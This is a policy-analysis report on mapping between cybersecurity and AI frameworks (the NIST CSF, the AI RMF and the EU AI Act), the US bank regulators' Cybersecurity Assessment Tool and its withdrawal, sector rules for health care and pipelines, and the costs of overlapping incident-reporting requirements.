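In a full deployment, the 12 controls covered an average of 91.7% of the obligations counted, but the count left out parts of both frameworks. The analysis dropped eight of the Act's roughly 45 requirements because they concerned outside bodies such as product certifiers and market regulators. It also dropped ten of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, on organizational context and engagement with affected groups. The controls covered 34 of the remaining 37 obligations in the Act (91.9%) and 55 of the remaining 62 in the AI RMF, or about three-quarters of each full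 framework. The uncovered obligations include internal audits, product registration and the Act's conformity procedures, which an organization still has to handle one framework at a time.

The saving in paperwork is less certain. One set of 20 documents replaced the 37 that separate compliance efforts would need, a 46% reduction, but Butt and colleagues drew up both lists. They tested the controls on four invented road systems, without an auditor or regulator. Their software confirmed that every obligation had an unbroken link to a control and a document, but not that the links were correct. For example, they cite section A.15 of ISO/IEC 42001 for human oversight, but the standard's control groups run only from A.2 to A.10.

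### Whether software can do the mapping

Mapping by hand is slow because an expert comparing two frameworks of 100 items each has 10,000 pairs to consider. Simple text matching is a poor substitute. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues found that keyword overlap reproduced their hand-made links badly, with an F1 score of about 0.30 (F1 combines the share of correct links found with the share of proposed links that are correct, and 1 is perfect). In *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of secure software practices, hand-made links agreed far better with an outside reference than links based on text similarity did, although a single person made and reviewed the hand-made links.

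Language models do better than keywords, but the published tests are small. Hamer and colleagues tried three models on 150 pairs that two researchers had judged by hand. The one they chose, GPT-4o mini, matched the researchers' answers on 82% of the pairs and cost about 3% as much as the others. That percentage may overstate how well it did, because if most pairs in a sample are unrelated, a program that always answered "no" would also score well. GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024, and far more capable ones now exist.

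In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), of Japan's AI Safety Institute, tested how well language models compare AI policy documents. They paired the research agenda of the UK's AI security institute with each of nine other documents, including a White House order and South Korea's AI law. Five models scored the similarity of each pair on 15 topics, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three experts then scored two of the pairs.

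The models' scores differed from the experts' by one to two points on average. A two-point error is too large for compliance decisions, because it turns "limited overlap" into "largely aligned". The choice of model also changed the scores more than the choice of expert did. The experts mostly agreed with each other, though this may be partly because they had all read the same machine-written summaries before scoring.

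The models probably did worse because Semitsu and colleagues gave them no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, and because all five were openly available models, weaker than the best commercial ones. But a separate model, ChatGPT-5.2, had made their task easier by extracting the relevant passages and sorting them by topic, so the results exclude any mistakes at that stage. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using such systems to draft comparisons for people to check.

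Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues added an automatic check instead. A language model can propose links, but their program rejects any proposal that names a requirement outside its catalog or conflicts with NIST's published references. This catches invented requirements, but the check is only as good as those references and may reject a correct link that NIST's experts missed. The team's hand-made links matched the references exactly in four of seven cases. In the other three, the team had picked a neighboring control from the same ISO family, which they did not count as an error. An auditor might count it as one if the neighboring control requires something different.

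### What a new version does to old maps

A crosswalk maps one version of a document to one version of another. NIST's 2020 *Informative Reference Catalog* lists crosswalks between CSF 1.1 and other documents, including version 7.1 of the CIS Controls, a popular list of security measures, and version 9.3.1 of the HITRUST framework for health care and other industries. When NIST released CSF 2.0, all of these crosswalks still referred to the old version.

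Some changes affected only the labels. For example, the supplier outcomes got new codes when they moved to Govern, even where their meaning stayed the same. Other changes were harder to handle. The old PR.AC-1 covered credentials that are "issued, managed, verified, revoked, and audited". Its closest successor, PR.AA-01, keeps only "managed". If managing a credential includes auditing it, the two outcomes are equal. Otherwise, the new one is narrower. Someone who had linked a rule on account audits to the old outcome would have to decide whether the link still held.

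Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory relations for comparing two versions of a standard. A mapper can copy the old links wherever the old and new outcomes are equal. If the new outcome is broader, the old links still apply but may cover less of it. If it is narrower, the mapper may have to remove some links. For outcomes with no predecessor, the mapper has to search for new links. When NIST published its draft method, Executive Gov (2023) reported that users could apply it to produce the equivalent of the original references for CSF 2.0.

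The other document may have changed too. CIS released version 8 of its controls in 2021. A company that wanted to reuse the old map in 2024 would have needed to chain three maps: from CSF 2.0 to 1.1, from 1.1 to version 7.1 of the controls, and from 7.1 to version 8. By the arithmetic above, even if each map had exact matches for 90 of every 100 items, the chain would guarantee only 70. Mapping the two current versions directly avoids this loss but takes more work.

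The AI crosswalks will soon need updating too, because NIST is revising the AI RMF and the published maps refer to version 1.0. Changes in the law can also make a map's dates wrong without affecting its links. In their April 2026 catalog, Butt and colleagues listed August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules, though they noted a proposal to delay it. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those rules until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

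## How regulators came to read the same framework differently

Even an exact crosswalk shows only that two documents contain the same outcome, not how well an organization has to achieve it, and regulators often disagree about that.

One CSF outcome makes an organization's leaders responsible for cybersecurity risk. A bank could claim to achieve it whether its directors read one security report a year or question the head of security every month. The CSF's tiers describe such differences in rigor, but NIST does not prescribe a tier for anyone. Examiners still have to decide whether a bank's practice is good enough, so each authority sets its own standard. It may publish a form with graded levels, restate the outcome in the language of its rulebook, or decide which documents count as proof. Once its examiners have trained on that version and companies have built their records around it, the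 authority has a reason to keep it even when NIST revises the original.

US bank regulators went through this process within a year and a half of the CSF's release.

### The bank regulators' tool

Federal and state regulators of banks and credit unions agree on common examination standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In the summer of 2014, its members tried out a cybersecurity examination procedure at more than 500 community institutions, according to *Cybersecurity* (2015), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The council developed the procedure into the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool and released it on June 30, 2015, as a voluntary self-assessment for banks.

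The first part measures inherent risk, meaning the risk a bank runs before it puts any safeguards in place. The edition by the FFIEC (2017) lists 39 items, such as products, connections and staffing, and the bank picks one of five levels for each. Three of them look like this:

| | Least | Minimal | Moderate | Significant | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Under 50 | 50–2,000 | 2,001–10,000 | 10,001–50,000 | Over 50,000 |
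| Outside firms with access to internal systems | None | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–25 | Over 25 |
| Prepaid cards outstanding | None | Under 5,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 10,001–20,000 | Over 20,000 |

A bank with 45 employees, eight outside firms on its network and 7,000 prepaid cards would be at the lowest level for staff and the middle level for outside firms and prepaid cards. Managers can use the level where most of their answers fall as the bank's overall profile.

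The second part measures maturity, or how developed the bank's safeguards are, in five domains, including oversight, security controls and dependence on outside firms. Each domain has five levels: baseline, evolving, intermediate, advanced and innovative. At baseline, managers give the board a written report on information security at least once a year. At the evolving level, the board also reviews and approves the cybersecurity program every year. The tool thus grades differences like this one, which the CSF leaves open.

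A bank reaches a maturity level only if it meets every statement at that level and all lower levels. The FFIEC set no required level but advised that maturity should generally rise with inherent risk.

In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2015), the regulators answered 18 public comments and explained why they had not simply used the CSF. They argued that banks face unique risks and need a more detailed framework, and that many smaller institutions had asked for a way to assess themselves. One commenter feared that a separate tool would weaken the CSF as a common language between industries. In response, the regulators pointed to an appendix, reviewed by NIST, that maps the tool to the CSF.

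The added detail still left room for interpretation. Commenters complained that many of the tool's statements were subjective, and eight of the 18 asked for more explanation.

### How a voluntary tool became an expected one

The regulators repeated many times that no bank had to use the tool. But they used it differently themselves, as bulletins and a list in the FSSCC's *Views on the Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Security* (2016), a letter from the finance industry's coordinating council to NIST, show:

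| Authority | What it did with the tool in 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|
| OCC | Had its examiners apply the tool, with a first round at every bank due by the end of 2017 |
| FDIC | Told its staff to discuss the tool with bank managers |
| Credit union regulator (NCUA) | Encouraged all credit unions to use it and planned to add it to examinations |
| Texas | Required all state banks to measure their cyber risk and maturity by December 31, 2015, and recommended the tool |
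| Massachusetts | Told banks to complete the tool by March 31, 2016, or call to discuss an alternative |
| Maine | Requested completed assessments from November 1, 2015 |

In American Banker's *Cyber Risk Tool Now 'Voluntary' in Name Only, Banks Fear*, Kevin Petrasic, a lawyer and former regulator, described the FDIC's approach as "sort of quotes around voluntary". The article's title was close to the truth for state banks in Texas. The Texas Department of Banking's *Cybersecurity Assessments & the FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2015) told banks that "measuring risk and preparedness have never been optional elements of banking". A bank that preferred another method, such as the CSF, had to contact the department's staff, so filling in the recommended form was easier.

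National banks were in a different position because their examiners would apply the tool even if a bank chose not to complete it. The OCC's *Cybersecurity* (2016) stated that examiners would not cite a bank solely for missing a statement or a maturity level. But the baseline statements restated existing law and guidance, so a bank that fell short of baseline might have broken a rule or might receive a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism addressed to its managers and board.

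The regulators could fairly defend the baseline, since it only collected existing duties in one place. The levels above it are harder to defend as voluntary. The FFIEC defines them as going beyond what the law requires, yet Texas told its banks that their appropriate level might be higher than baseline, depending on their risk.

The dispute over how long the tool took to complete also suggests that banks expected to have to support their answers in an examination. The regulators estimated that it would take from 80 hours at the smallest institutions to 180 at the largest. One commenter expected hundreds of hours at small institutions and 1,000 to 2,000 or more at large ones, including the time needed to collect supporting documents for an examination. The regulators left out examination preparation because the law on paperwork estimates did not cover it.

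The industry's letter listed 24 cybersecurity initiatives by financial authorities and others since April 2014 as evidence that regulators were moving away from the CSF. That count is too high, because it includes NIST's own request for comments on the CSF and a proposed export control on hacking software. But five of the 24 concern the assessment tool alone, which supports the narrower complaint that one shared document had turned into several different expectations within seven months.

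### Why the tool went out of date

In early 2016, an official at the association of state bank supervisors told American Banker that the council would keep the tool up to date. The council revised it once, in May 2017, and addressed one early complaint by letting a bank count a statement as met if it had an equivalent safeguard. NIST revised the CSF in 2018 and 2024, while the industry updated the CRI Profile almost every year.

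By 2019 the FFIEC was presenting the tool as one of several options. A statement published by the NCUA listed it alongside the CSF, the industry's profile and the CIS Controls.

Small and large banks asked regulators for different things. In July 2022, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) asked them to keep the tool and set up a working group to review it regularly. The ICBA's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2022) cited a survey in which 89% of institutions used the tool, and argued that switching would waste the money they had already spent. The survey came from Tandem, which sells compliance software to such institutions, so its respondents may not be typical. Two months later, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, urged regulators to make more use of the CRI Profile. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI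 urge FFIEC to embrace industry-developed Cyber Profile* (2022), they argued that a widely used standard would mean fewer custom examinations and make it easier to hire examiners who already knew the material.

The split probably reflects how many regulators each kind of bank answers to. A global bank saves time when its many regulators share a vocabulary. A small bank with one or two regulators benefits less from that and more from a form that shows how much security is enough.

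The tool's design also made it age quickly. Its risk levels depended on fixed counts of cards, devices and connections, and its maturity statements were based on practices that regulators wrote down in 2015. Julie Rohlena of U.S. Bank called it "a static model" that could not reflect changing risks (quoted in Carlson, 2025, *The nine lives of the FFIEC cyber assessment tool*).

### What replaced it, and what small banks lost

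On August 29, 2024, the council announced that it would withdraw the tool on August 31, 2025. The FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* describes the tool's basic controls as still sound, but the council had decided not to rewrite it for CSF 2.0 and other new government resources. It pointed banks to four alternatives without endorsing any:

- CSF 2.0
- the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a short list of priority measures from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
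- the CRI Profile
- the CIS Controls

CISA was also due to publish finance-specific goals in 2024, but they were still in development a year later, according to *Cybersecurity Risks and Resources* (Pasternak, 2025), an article by a Federal Reserve analyst.

The authorities also differed over the withdrawal. The NCUA kept the version it had derived from the tool. State supervisors were harsher than the council. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) called the tool "inadequate" on its own, though banks could keep using it. The conference also told banks that they were still expected to assess themselves. The Texas Department of Banking's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council Announces the Sunset of Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2024) reminded state banks that they were still required to assess their maturity every year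 and urged them to choose another tool.

The tool's defenders most regret losing its risk profile. Trey Maust, executive chairman of Lewis and Clark Bank, told Carlson that the tool was "unparalleled" in measuring a bank's inherent risk. Boards could use the result to check that their safeguards matched the bank's exposure. Maust wants a regularly updated successor.

The complaint is partly justified, because the alternatives do not measure what the old questionnaire did. The CSF has no risk questionnaire, and the CRI Profile sorts institutions into tiers by how much their failure would hurt the economy. Two small banks could land in the same tier even if one kept everything on its own computers and the other gave a dozen suppliers access to its network. The old questionnaire would have separated them. A bank can keep its copy of the questionnaire, but the thresholds in it will become less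 meaningful each year.

Many small institutions appear to have chosen the least prescriptive replacement. Tandem's *The Retirement of the CAT as a Cybersecurity Framework* describes a 2025 webinar poll of more than 420 institutions, in which nearly three-quarters named the CSF as a likely replacement. Respondents could choose more than one, and a software company's webinar audience is not a random sample. Still, a bank that moves from the CAT to the CSF loses the CAT's five graded levels and has to set its own.

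Examiners have not filled that gap with a common standard. The FFIEC warned that none of the four alternatives is an examination program, and the Federal Reserve's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Sunset Statement* (2024) adds that examiners may raise matters the tools do not cover. Withdrawing the assessment tool moved banks toward a shared vocabulary, since CISA's goals and the CRI Profile both follow the CSF, but it also made it harder for a small bank to predict what its examiner will consider enough.

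### Health care: credit for the past year

Congress gave health regulators a different use for the same framework. *Public Law 116-321*, signed on January 5, 2021, requires the health department to consider an organization's "recognized security practices" when it enforces HIPAA. According to the American Hospital Association (2021), these include practices under the CSF and health care practices that government and industry developed under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015.

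An organization has to show that it had its practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. According to LexBlog's summary of the law, the department can then reduce a fine, end an audit early or agree to milder remedies. The law does not let the department increase a fine for a lack of such practices. The law firm Covington noted in *HITECH Amendment Provides Some Protection for Covered Entities and Business Associates* (2021) that the law is not a complete safe harbor. The department has to consider the evidence but decides how much weight to give it.

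The department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, was asking about these practices in investigations and audits by August 2021, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). It did so without writing a rule. In December 2021 a spokesperson told Report on Patient Privacy (2021) that the law had applied since its enactment. The office asked for public comments in April 2022 and issued guidance later that year. The 12-month test was still in the federal code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Recognition of Security Practices*.

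According to HIPAA Guide's *OCR Issues Guidance on HITECH Recognized Security Practices*, an organization must show that its practices covered the whole enterprise and ran continuously for the 12 months. A hospital that adopted the CSF in March and suffered a breach in October would get no credit under this law, however good its security was by then. An examiner visiting a similar bank in October would care mainly about what the bank was doing at the time and what it planned to fix.

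### Pipelines: from specific orders back to outcomes

Pipeline regulation moved from voluntary guidance to mandatory requirements much faster than banking regulation did. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, relied for years on voluntary guidelines, and the 2018 edition grouped its cybersecurity measures under the CSF's functions. In May 2021, criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, and the company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days.

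TSA used its emergency powers to issue a directive that month. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 ordered specific technical measures. Operators objected that some of these measures suited office computers better than pipeline control equipment, which is hard to restart or patch.

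In July 2022, TSA replaced most of the specific measures with required outcomes. An operator must separate its business and industrial networks so that one can keep running if an attacker gets into the other. It must also control access, monitor for attacks and manage software updates according to risk. Each operator writes a plan for achieving these outcomes and must follow it once TSA approves it. TSA therefore decides how much rigor is enough for each company separately, whereas the bank regulators had tried to do so with a single form.

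Directives expire unless TSA renews them, which it has done repeatedly. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule based on the CSF and CISA's performance goals.

### State laws: a framework as a defense

State legislatures have given frameworks a role in lawsuits. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 recognizes several besides the CSF, including SP 800-53, the CIS Controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. It ties the required scale of a security program to factors such as the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. After a framework is revised, a company has one year to conform to the new version. For CSF 2.0, that year ended in February 2025.

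Other states copied the idea but changed the reward:

- Utah, like Ohio, offers a defense against certain breach claims (2021).
- Connecticut protects companies from punitive damages but not from ordinary ones (2021).
- Texas also limits its protection to punitive damages, and only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees (2025).

Texas bases its requirements on company size. A company with fewer than 20 employees needs only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, a company with 20 to 99 needs the first group of CIS Controls, and a larger company has to follow a full framework.

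Under these laws, no examiner checks whether a company's program "reasonably conforms" to the CSF, in Ohio's phrase. The company has to prove that only after a breach, against a plaintiff's experts, so it can follow the CSF for years without learning whether a court would agree that it did.

### Which differences came from risk

If a company kept the same systems and customers but changed its regulator or state, any change in its requirements would come from the authority's mandate rather than from a difference in risk.

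Most of the differences in the bank case fail this test. A Texas state bank that converted to a national charter in 2016 would have gone from having to assess itself to having an examiner apply the tool. Since September 2025, credit unions have had a version of the tool that their regulator supports, while community banks of the same size with the same suppliers have not. The differences between state safe-harbor laws also fail the test, because a breach does the same harm on either side of a state line.

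Other differences reflect actual differences in risk. The tool's risk profile led to higher expectations for banks with more connections, regardless of which agency supervised them. TSA's requirement for separate networks addressed a danger specific to industries that run physical equipment, which the Colonial Pipeline attack had just demonstrated.

The bank regulators were only partly right that finance needed its own content, because some of what looked like a banking risk in 2015 was a gap in the general framework. In 2016 the industry council objected to the tool's separate vocabulary but agreed that it "appropriately" covered governance, internal audit and suppliers, which the CSF of the time did not address explicitly. But factories and hospitals also have boards and suppliers, and NIST later added a Govern function for every industry, which includes supplier risk.

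Regulators with different mandates can still have good reason to require different evidence. The Office for Civil Rights decides on penalties for past conduct, so it has to look at the past year. The Defense Department requires contractor certification to protect its own information, and it wants proof before it awards the contract. A shared text would not remove those differences, because the authorities need the evidence for different decisions. The OCC, the FDIC and the Texas department were all judging whether a bank was safe, so their disagreement is the easiest to avoid.

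## What overlapping cybersecurity rules cost

Companies that answer to several regulators have complained for years about having to meet similar rules in different forms. Their complaints are good evidence that the rules overlap but weaker evidence of what the overlap costs, because nearly every figure comes from those who bear the burden or those who offer a remedy.

### What companies told the White House

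In August 2023, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, asked the public where cybersecurity rules conflict or repeat each other. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) describes the 86 responses, totaling more than 2,000 pages. Sixteen came from information technology, ten from finance, eight each from energy and health care, and two from defense. Many respondents were associations, and by ONCD's count the responses represent over 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations.

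Few regulators or consumer groups replied, though New York State and the association of state utility commissioners did, and two consumer groups replied jointly. Most of the other replies came from companies that have to follow the rules, their associations, or firms that sell them technology and advice. Their answers show which rules cause trouble, but not how much good those rules do.

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers reported that federal auditors reach inconsistent findings about the same state data center. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power, wrote that the body responsible for the power grid's mandatory standards accepts no other standard, even a more demanding one. One member of a group run by Aspen Digital, a nonprofit, had to meet the security baselines of more than 100 countries and over 500 standards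 set by individual customers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, by contrast, was satisfied with the existing rules, probably because nuclear plants answer mainly to one federal regulator.

### Why they wanted a baseline and exceptions to it

ONCD distinguishes three steps that people often call harmonization. In its login security example, regulators align their rules when they all require access controls, harmonize them when they agree on which forms of multifactor authentication are acceptable, and practice reciprocity when one regulator accepts another's finding that a company uses the method properly.

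Most respondents wanted a common baseline, usually the CSF, partly because of suppliers. Banks must check the security of their outside providers, and the finance industry's coordinating council, the FSSCC, argued that higher standards for those providers would make the checks less work. Electric companies reported that they have little power to make equipment manufacturers improve. A baseline would also address the problem Microsoft considered most costly, that regulators with the same objective each write their own text. Verizon added that a baseline needs a minimum level, because a company can use the CSF and still run a minimal program.

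Respondents wanted tailored rules because a uniform rule can fit some equipment badly. The Aerospace Industries Association pointed out that most frameworks focus on office computers, while its members also run industrial machinery. Makers of medical imaging equipment warned that costs would rise if regulators applied requirements suited to some industries to every industry. Google's proposal, which was typical, would let sectors add requirements to the baseline as long as the additions did not duplicate it.

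Despite this apparent consensus, the parties dispute who may add to the baseline. ONCD asked about a baseline that sector regulators could exceed, and New York wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules. The mortgage bankers, the railroads, the wireless industry and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted federal law to override state rules, which would stop states from exceeding the baseline. New York might then lose its requirement for multifactor login on every system. If states can still set stricter rules, a company that operates in all fifty will still have to check fifty sets of additions.

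### What GAO heard and counted

Congress asked GAO to look into the same problem. For *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), GAO held two panels with 12 industry representatives. It chose the panelists at random, but only from organizations that had already cared enough to comment on ONCD's questions or on a proposed federal rule about reporting cyber incidents.

Several panelists (five to eight, in GAO's usage) agreed that industry spends significant resources on overlapping rules. One said that up to seven auditors could ask an organization in their sector for the same information. The panelists saw the least progress on reciprocity. But a few also credited federal rules with persuading executives to pay for security at all, so some compliance spending buys protection that companies would otherwise have put off.

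A third panel, of seven people, gave similar answers in GAO's follow-up, *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026). Several panelists complained that different frameworks contain nearly the same controls, which is hard to manage because somebody has to find each small difference.

In July 2026 GAO published a count of the rules themselves. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identifies 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private companies, issued by 37 agencies. Eighty of them require companies to send the government at least one of three kinds of report:

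| | Regulations | Incident reports | Security plans or technical information | Reviews, audits or assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Health care | 17 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Defense | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All regulations | 117 | 48 | 52 | 25 |

GAO calls these requirements potentially duplicative, but its staff compared the type of report each regulation requires, not the contents. No single firm is subject to all 15 financial rules on incidents, because they include separate rules for credit unions, national banks and derivatives markets.

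The count is too low in other ways because it leaves out state and foreign rules, as well as any document that a company hands over only when a regulator asks for it. Omitting those documents excludes much of what happens in a bank examination. The table lists just two rules on reviews and audits for finance, although the FSSCC's main complaint to ONCD was about the frequency and depth of examinations.

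### Testing the figures in circulation

In ONCD's summary, the FSSCC reported that many security chiefs at financial firms spend from 30% to more than 50% of their time on compliance. It cited "recent feedback" from firms but named no survey and no number of firms. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, said that by "some estimates", which it did not identify, large multinationals may spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets submitting compliance reports. Lobbyists and vendors often claim that security chiefs at financial firms spend up to 40% of their time on compliance, but the 40% comes from Marsh McLennan's claim about budgets.

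In 2025, a few of GAO's 12 panelists (two to four people) similarly estimated that their staff spent more than 50% of their time on compliance. Their estimates are not independent confirmation, because GAO drew its panelists from the same pool of commenters.

Even if these figures were exact, they would not show how much of the compliance burden comes from overlap, because they include all compliance work. Some of that work would be required by a single well-written rule, and a careful company would do some of it anyway. A security chief who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on compliance spends 16 hours on it. Removing every duplicate might save two of those hours or twelve, and we can't tell which from these figures.

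In the consultation, NASCIO told ONCD that 49% to 79% of federal agencies' cybersecurity requirements had conflicting parameters. Those percentages come from GAO's 2020 audit of four agencies and do not describe federal requirements in general.

The claims about savings are harder to check. On NIST's *CSF 1.1 General Perspectives*, a page of endorsements, Denyette DePiero of the American Bankers Association is quoted from November 8, 2018, crediting the CSF with reducing banks' "risk management burden" by 43% at the largest and 73% at the smallest. DePiero gave no survey or baseline. Supporters of the CRI Profile say it cuts the number of questions by 36% for the largest firms and 58% for the smallest.

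Both pairs of numbers probably come from counting statements. The assessment tool that bank regulators issued in 2015 contained 494 statements about a bank's safeguards. Applying the claimed cuts to that total gives:

| | Largest firms | Smallest firms |
|---|---|---|
| Statements left after the 2018 cuts (43% and 73%) | About 282 | About 133 |
| Statements left after the later cuts (36% and 58%) | About 316 | About 207 |

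The results for the largest firms are close to the length of the Profile, which had 277 statements in 2020 and has 318 now. If this reconstruction is right, the two claims differ because the Profile grew while the tool stayed the same. In any case, DePiero's figures could hardly have measured a change in workload, because the industry had released the Profile only two weeks before the speech.

Comparing the Profile with all 494 statements in the old tool also overstates its savings. Those statements covered every maturity level, and a small bank with few risks could reasonably stop at the baseline level, which had 123. For that bank, a Profile with 133 statements was slightly longer than the old tool, and one with 207 is much longer. A large bank that completed the whole tool would have saved some work, provided that its examiners accepted the Profile and did not also ask their own questions.

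The sources of these figures also have an interest in them, since the American Bankers Association promotes the Profile to regulators. Boston Consulting Group (2022) told NIST that using several frameworks adds to the compliance burden without much benefit for security. It gave no number, and its technology arm, BCG Platinion, helps maintain the Profile. These interests do not make the claims false, and banks may well save time with a shared list of questions, but counting statements does not measure how much.

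### What economists have measured

Economists have better evidence that fragmentation is costly, though not for cybersecurity in particular. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Journal of Finance, 2025), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova studied the effects of having several federal agencies oversee the same subject. They used the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, to measure how widely each subject is spread across agencies, and companies' annual reports to identify which subjects matter to each company.

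Companies with more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new firms from entering an industry and made small firms more likely to leave. Repeated requirements explained part of the effect, but inconsistency between agencies explained more.

That last finding suggests that two agencies do more harm by defining a cybersecurity incident differently than by asking for the same form. But the study covers federal regulation as a whole, so it cannot provide an estimate of the cost of cybersecurity overlap, and the Federal Register does not contain the state rules that banks and insurers complain about. Companies that deal with many agencies may also differ in other ways that affect their profits, such as running more complicated businesses, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of overlapping rules.

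### One attack, four reports

A shared framework saves little by itself. For example, one CSF outcome calls for organizations to notify internal and external stakeholders of incidents. A crosswalk would map dozens of reporting rules to that outcome, but organizations would still have to follow each rule.

Consider a publicly traded bank with a New York charter. At nine o'clock on a Monday morning it discovers that criminals have locked its payment systems, and it decides at once that the attack is serious and will matter to investors. It then has four reports to make:

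| Recipient | Time limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Its federal bank regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | Tuesday, 9 p.m. |
| New York's financial regulator | 72 hours after the bank determines that an incident has occurred | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| CISA, once its new rule takes effect | 72 hours after the bank reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
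| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after the bank decides that the incident is material | Friday, in a public filing |

CISA's rule will implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), it will also require companies to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. A bank that paid on Wednesday would have to file another report by Thursday.

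The rules' different triggers are a bigger burden than their deadlines. A bank could send everything on Tuesday, but it would still have to make four separate judgments during an attack about how severe it is. Some sectors have even less time, and one of GAO's panelists already had to report to a regulator within an hour.

Harmonization would remove part of this work. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security made eight recommendations, including a model definition of a reportable incident and model deadlines. If all four authorities adopted them, the bank would make one judgment and collect one set of facts. It would still answer four sets of follow-up questions and send four reports, a number that only reciprocity would reduce.

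But the four authorities want the information for different reasons. Bank regulators need early warning of trouble at an institution, CISA wants to warn other potential victims, and the SEC wants to protect investors. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers who want to harmonize reporting must tie it to these purposes. On that view, a bank regulator and CISA could reasonably share one confidential report, but the SEC could not rely on it, because investors need a public statement and attackers would read any technical details that statement included.

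Under CIRCIA, a company does not have to report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. According to GAO, CISA intends to explore with the financial sector how a single report could satisfy both sets of rules. But the 36-hour notice to bank regulators can be a short message, while CISA wants details, so the two reports may not count as substantially similar unless the bank regulators ask for more.

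### Why reciprocity is rare

Routine assessments have the same problem. The Southwestern Power Administration, another federal seller of electricity, told ONCD that where reciprocity is possible, it usually depends on the current auditor. Oil and gas associations blamed agencies that each see their mission as unique. Regulators also have good reason to be cautious, since they must answer for a breach even if they relied on someone else's inspection.

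Respondents disagreed about whether to start with harmonization or reciprocity. Microsoft argued that reciprocity cannot work until the requirements match, since a finding that a company meets a weaker rule does not show that it meets a stricter one. Airlines for America wanted the government to put reciprocity ahead of harmonization in its dealings with other countries. Harmonizing first makes more sense where requirements differ in substance, but where they differ only in wording, waiting for a common text can take years and gains little.

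Cloud services are the most promising case. StateRAMP, which checks cloud products for state governments, has worked with the federal program FedRAMP on reciprocity and was seeking similar arrangements with the FBI's criminal justice division and with HITRUST in health care. StateRAMP and FedRAMP both draw on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, so an assessor for one tests many of the controls that the other requires. That supports Microsoft's point, but a common text isn't enough by itself, because the programs still had to negotiate reciprocity.

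In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Pearl (2026) argues that AI-driven compliance makes regulatory inefficiency less important to fix than ever. AI can turn one set of facts into four reports, which would cut much of the clerical work, but it cannot make one regulator accept another's finding or settle which of two conflicting definitions applies. If reports take almost no work to produce, agencies will also have less reason to stop asking for them.

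### Where harmonization stood in late 2026

The federal effort has mostly stalled. ONCD had planned to test reciprocity in one part of a critical infrastructure sector and to finish in 2025. In September 2025 and June 2026, GAO asked the office about its role and plans, but it had received no answer when it published its count in July. In the same report, GAO said that a forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024 and that the executive branch had paused other harmonization work in 2025 while it reviewed the underlying policy. In its March 2026 strategy, the White House promised to streamline cyber regulations, but it had not released a plan by July.

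In September, GAO published the views of three more sectors, whose representatives again listed conflicting and redundant rules (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). That month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (2026, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*).

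CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on October 1, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a blog post by the email security company Paubox. The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until it takes effect, companies have one fewer report to make. Whether the new report eventually replaces any others depends on the agreements CISA reaches with the agencies that already collect them.

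## Whether adopting the cybersecurity framework improved security

Adapting and reconciling frameworks would be easier to justify if there were evidence that the CSF had made organizations safer. Many organizations use it, and some have improved their security while doing so. It is still unknown whether they suffered less harm as a result, because the available studies either measure something else or cannot separate the framework's effect from other causes.

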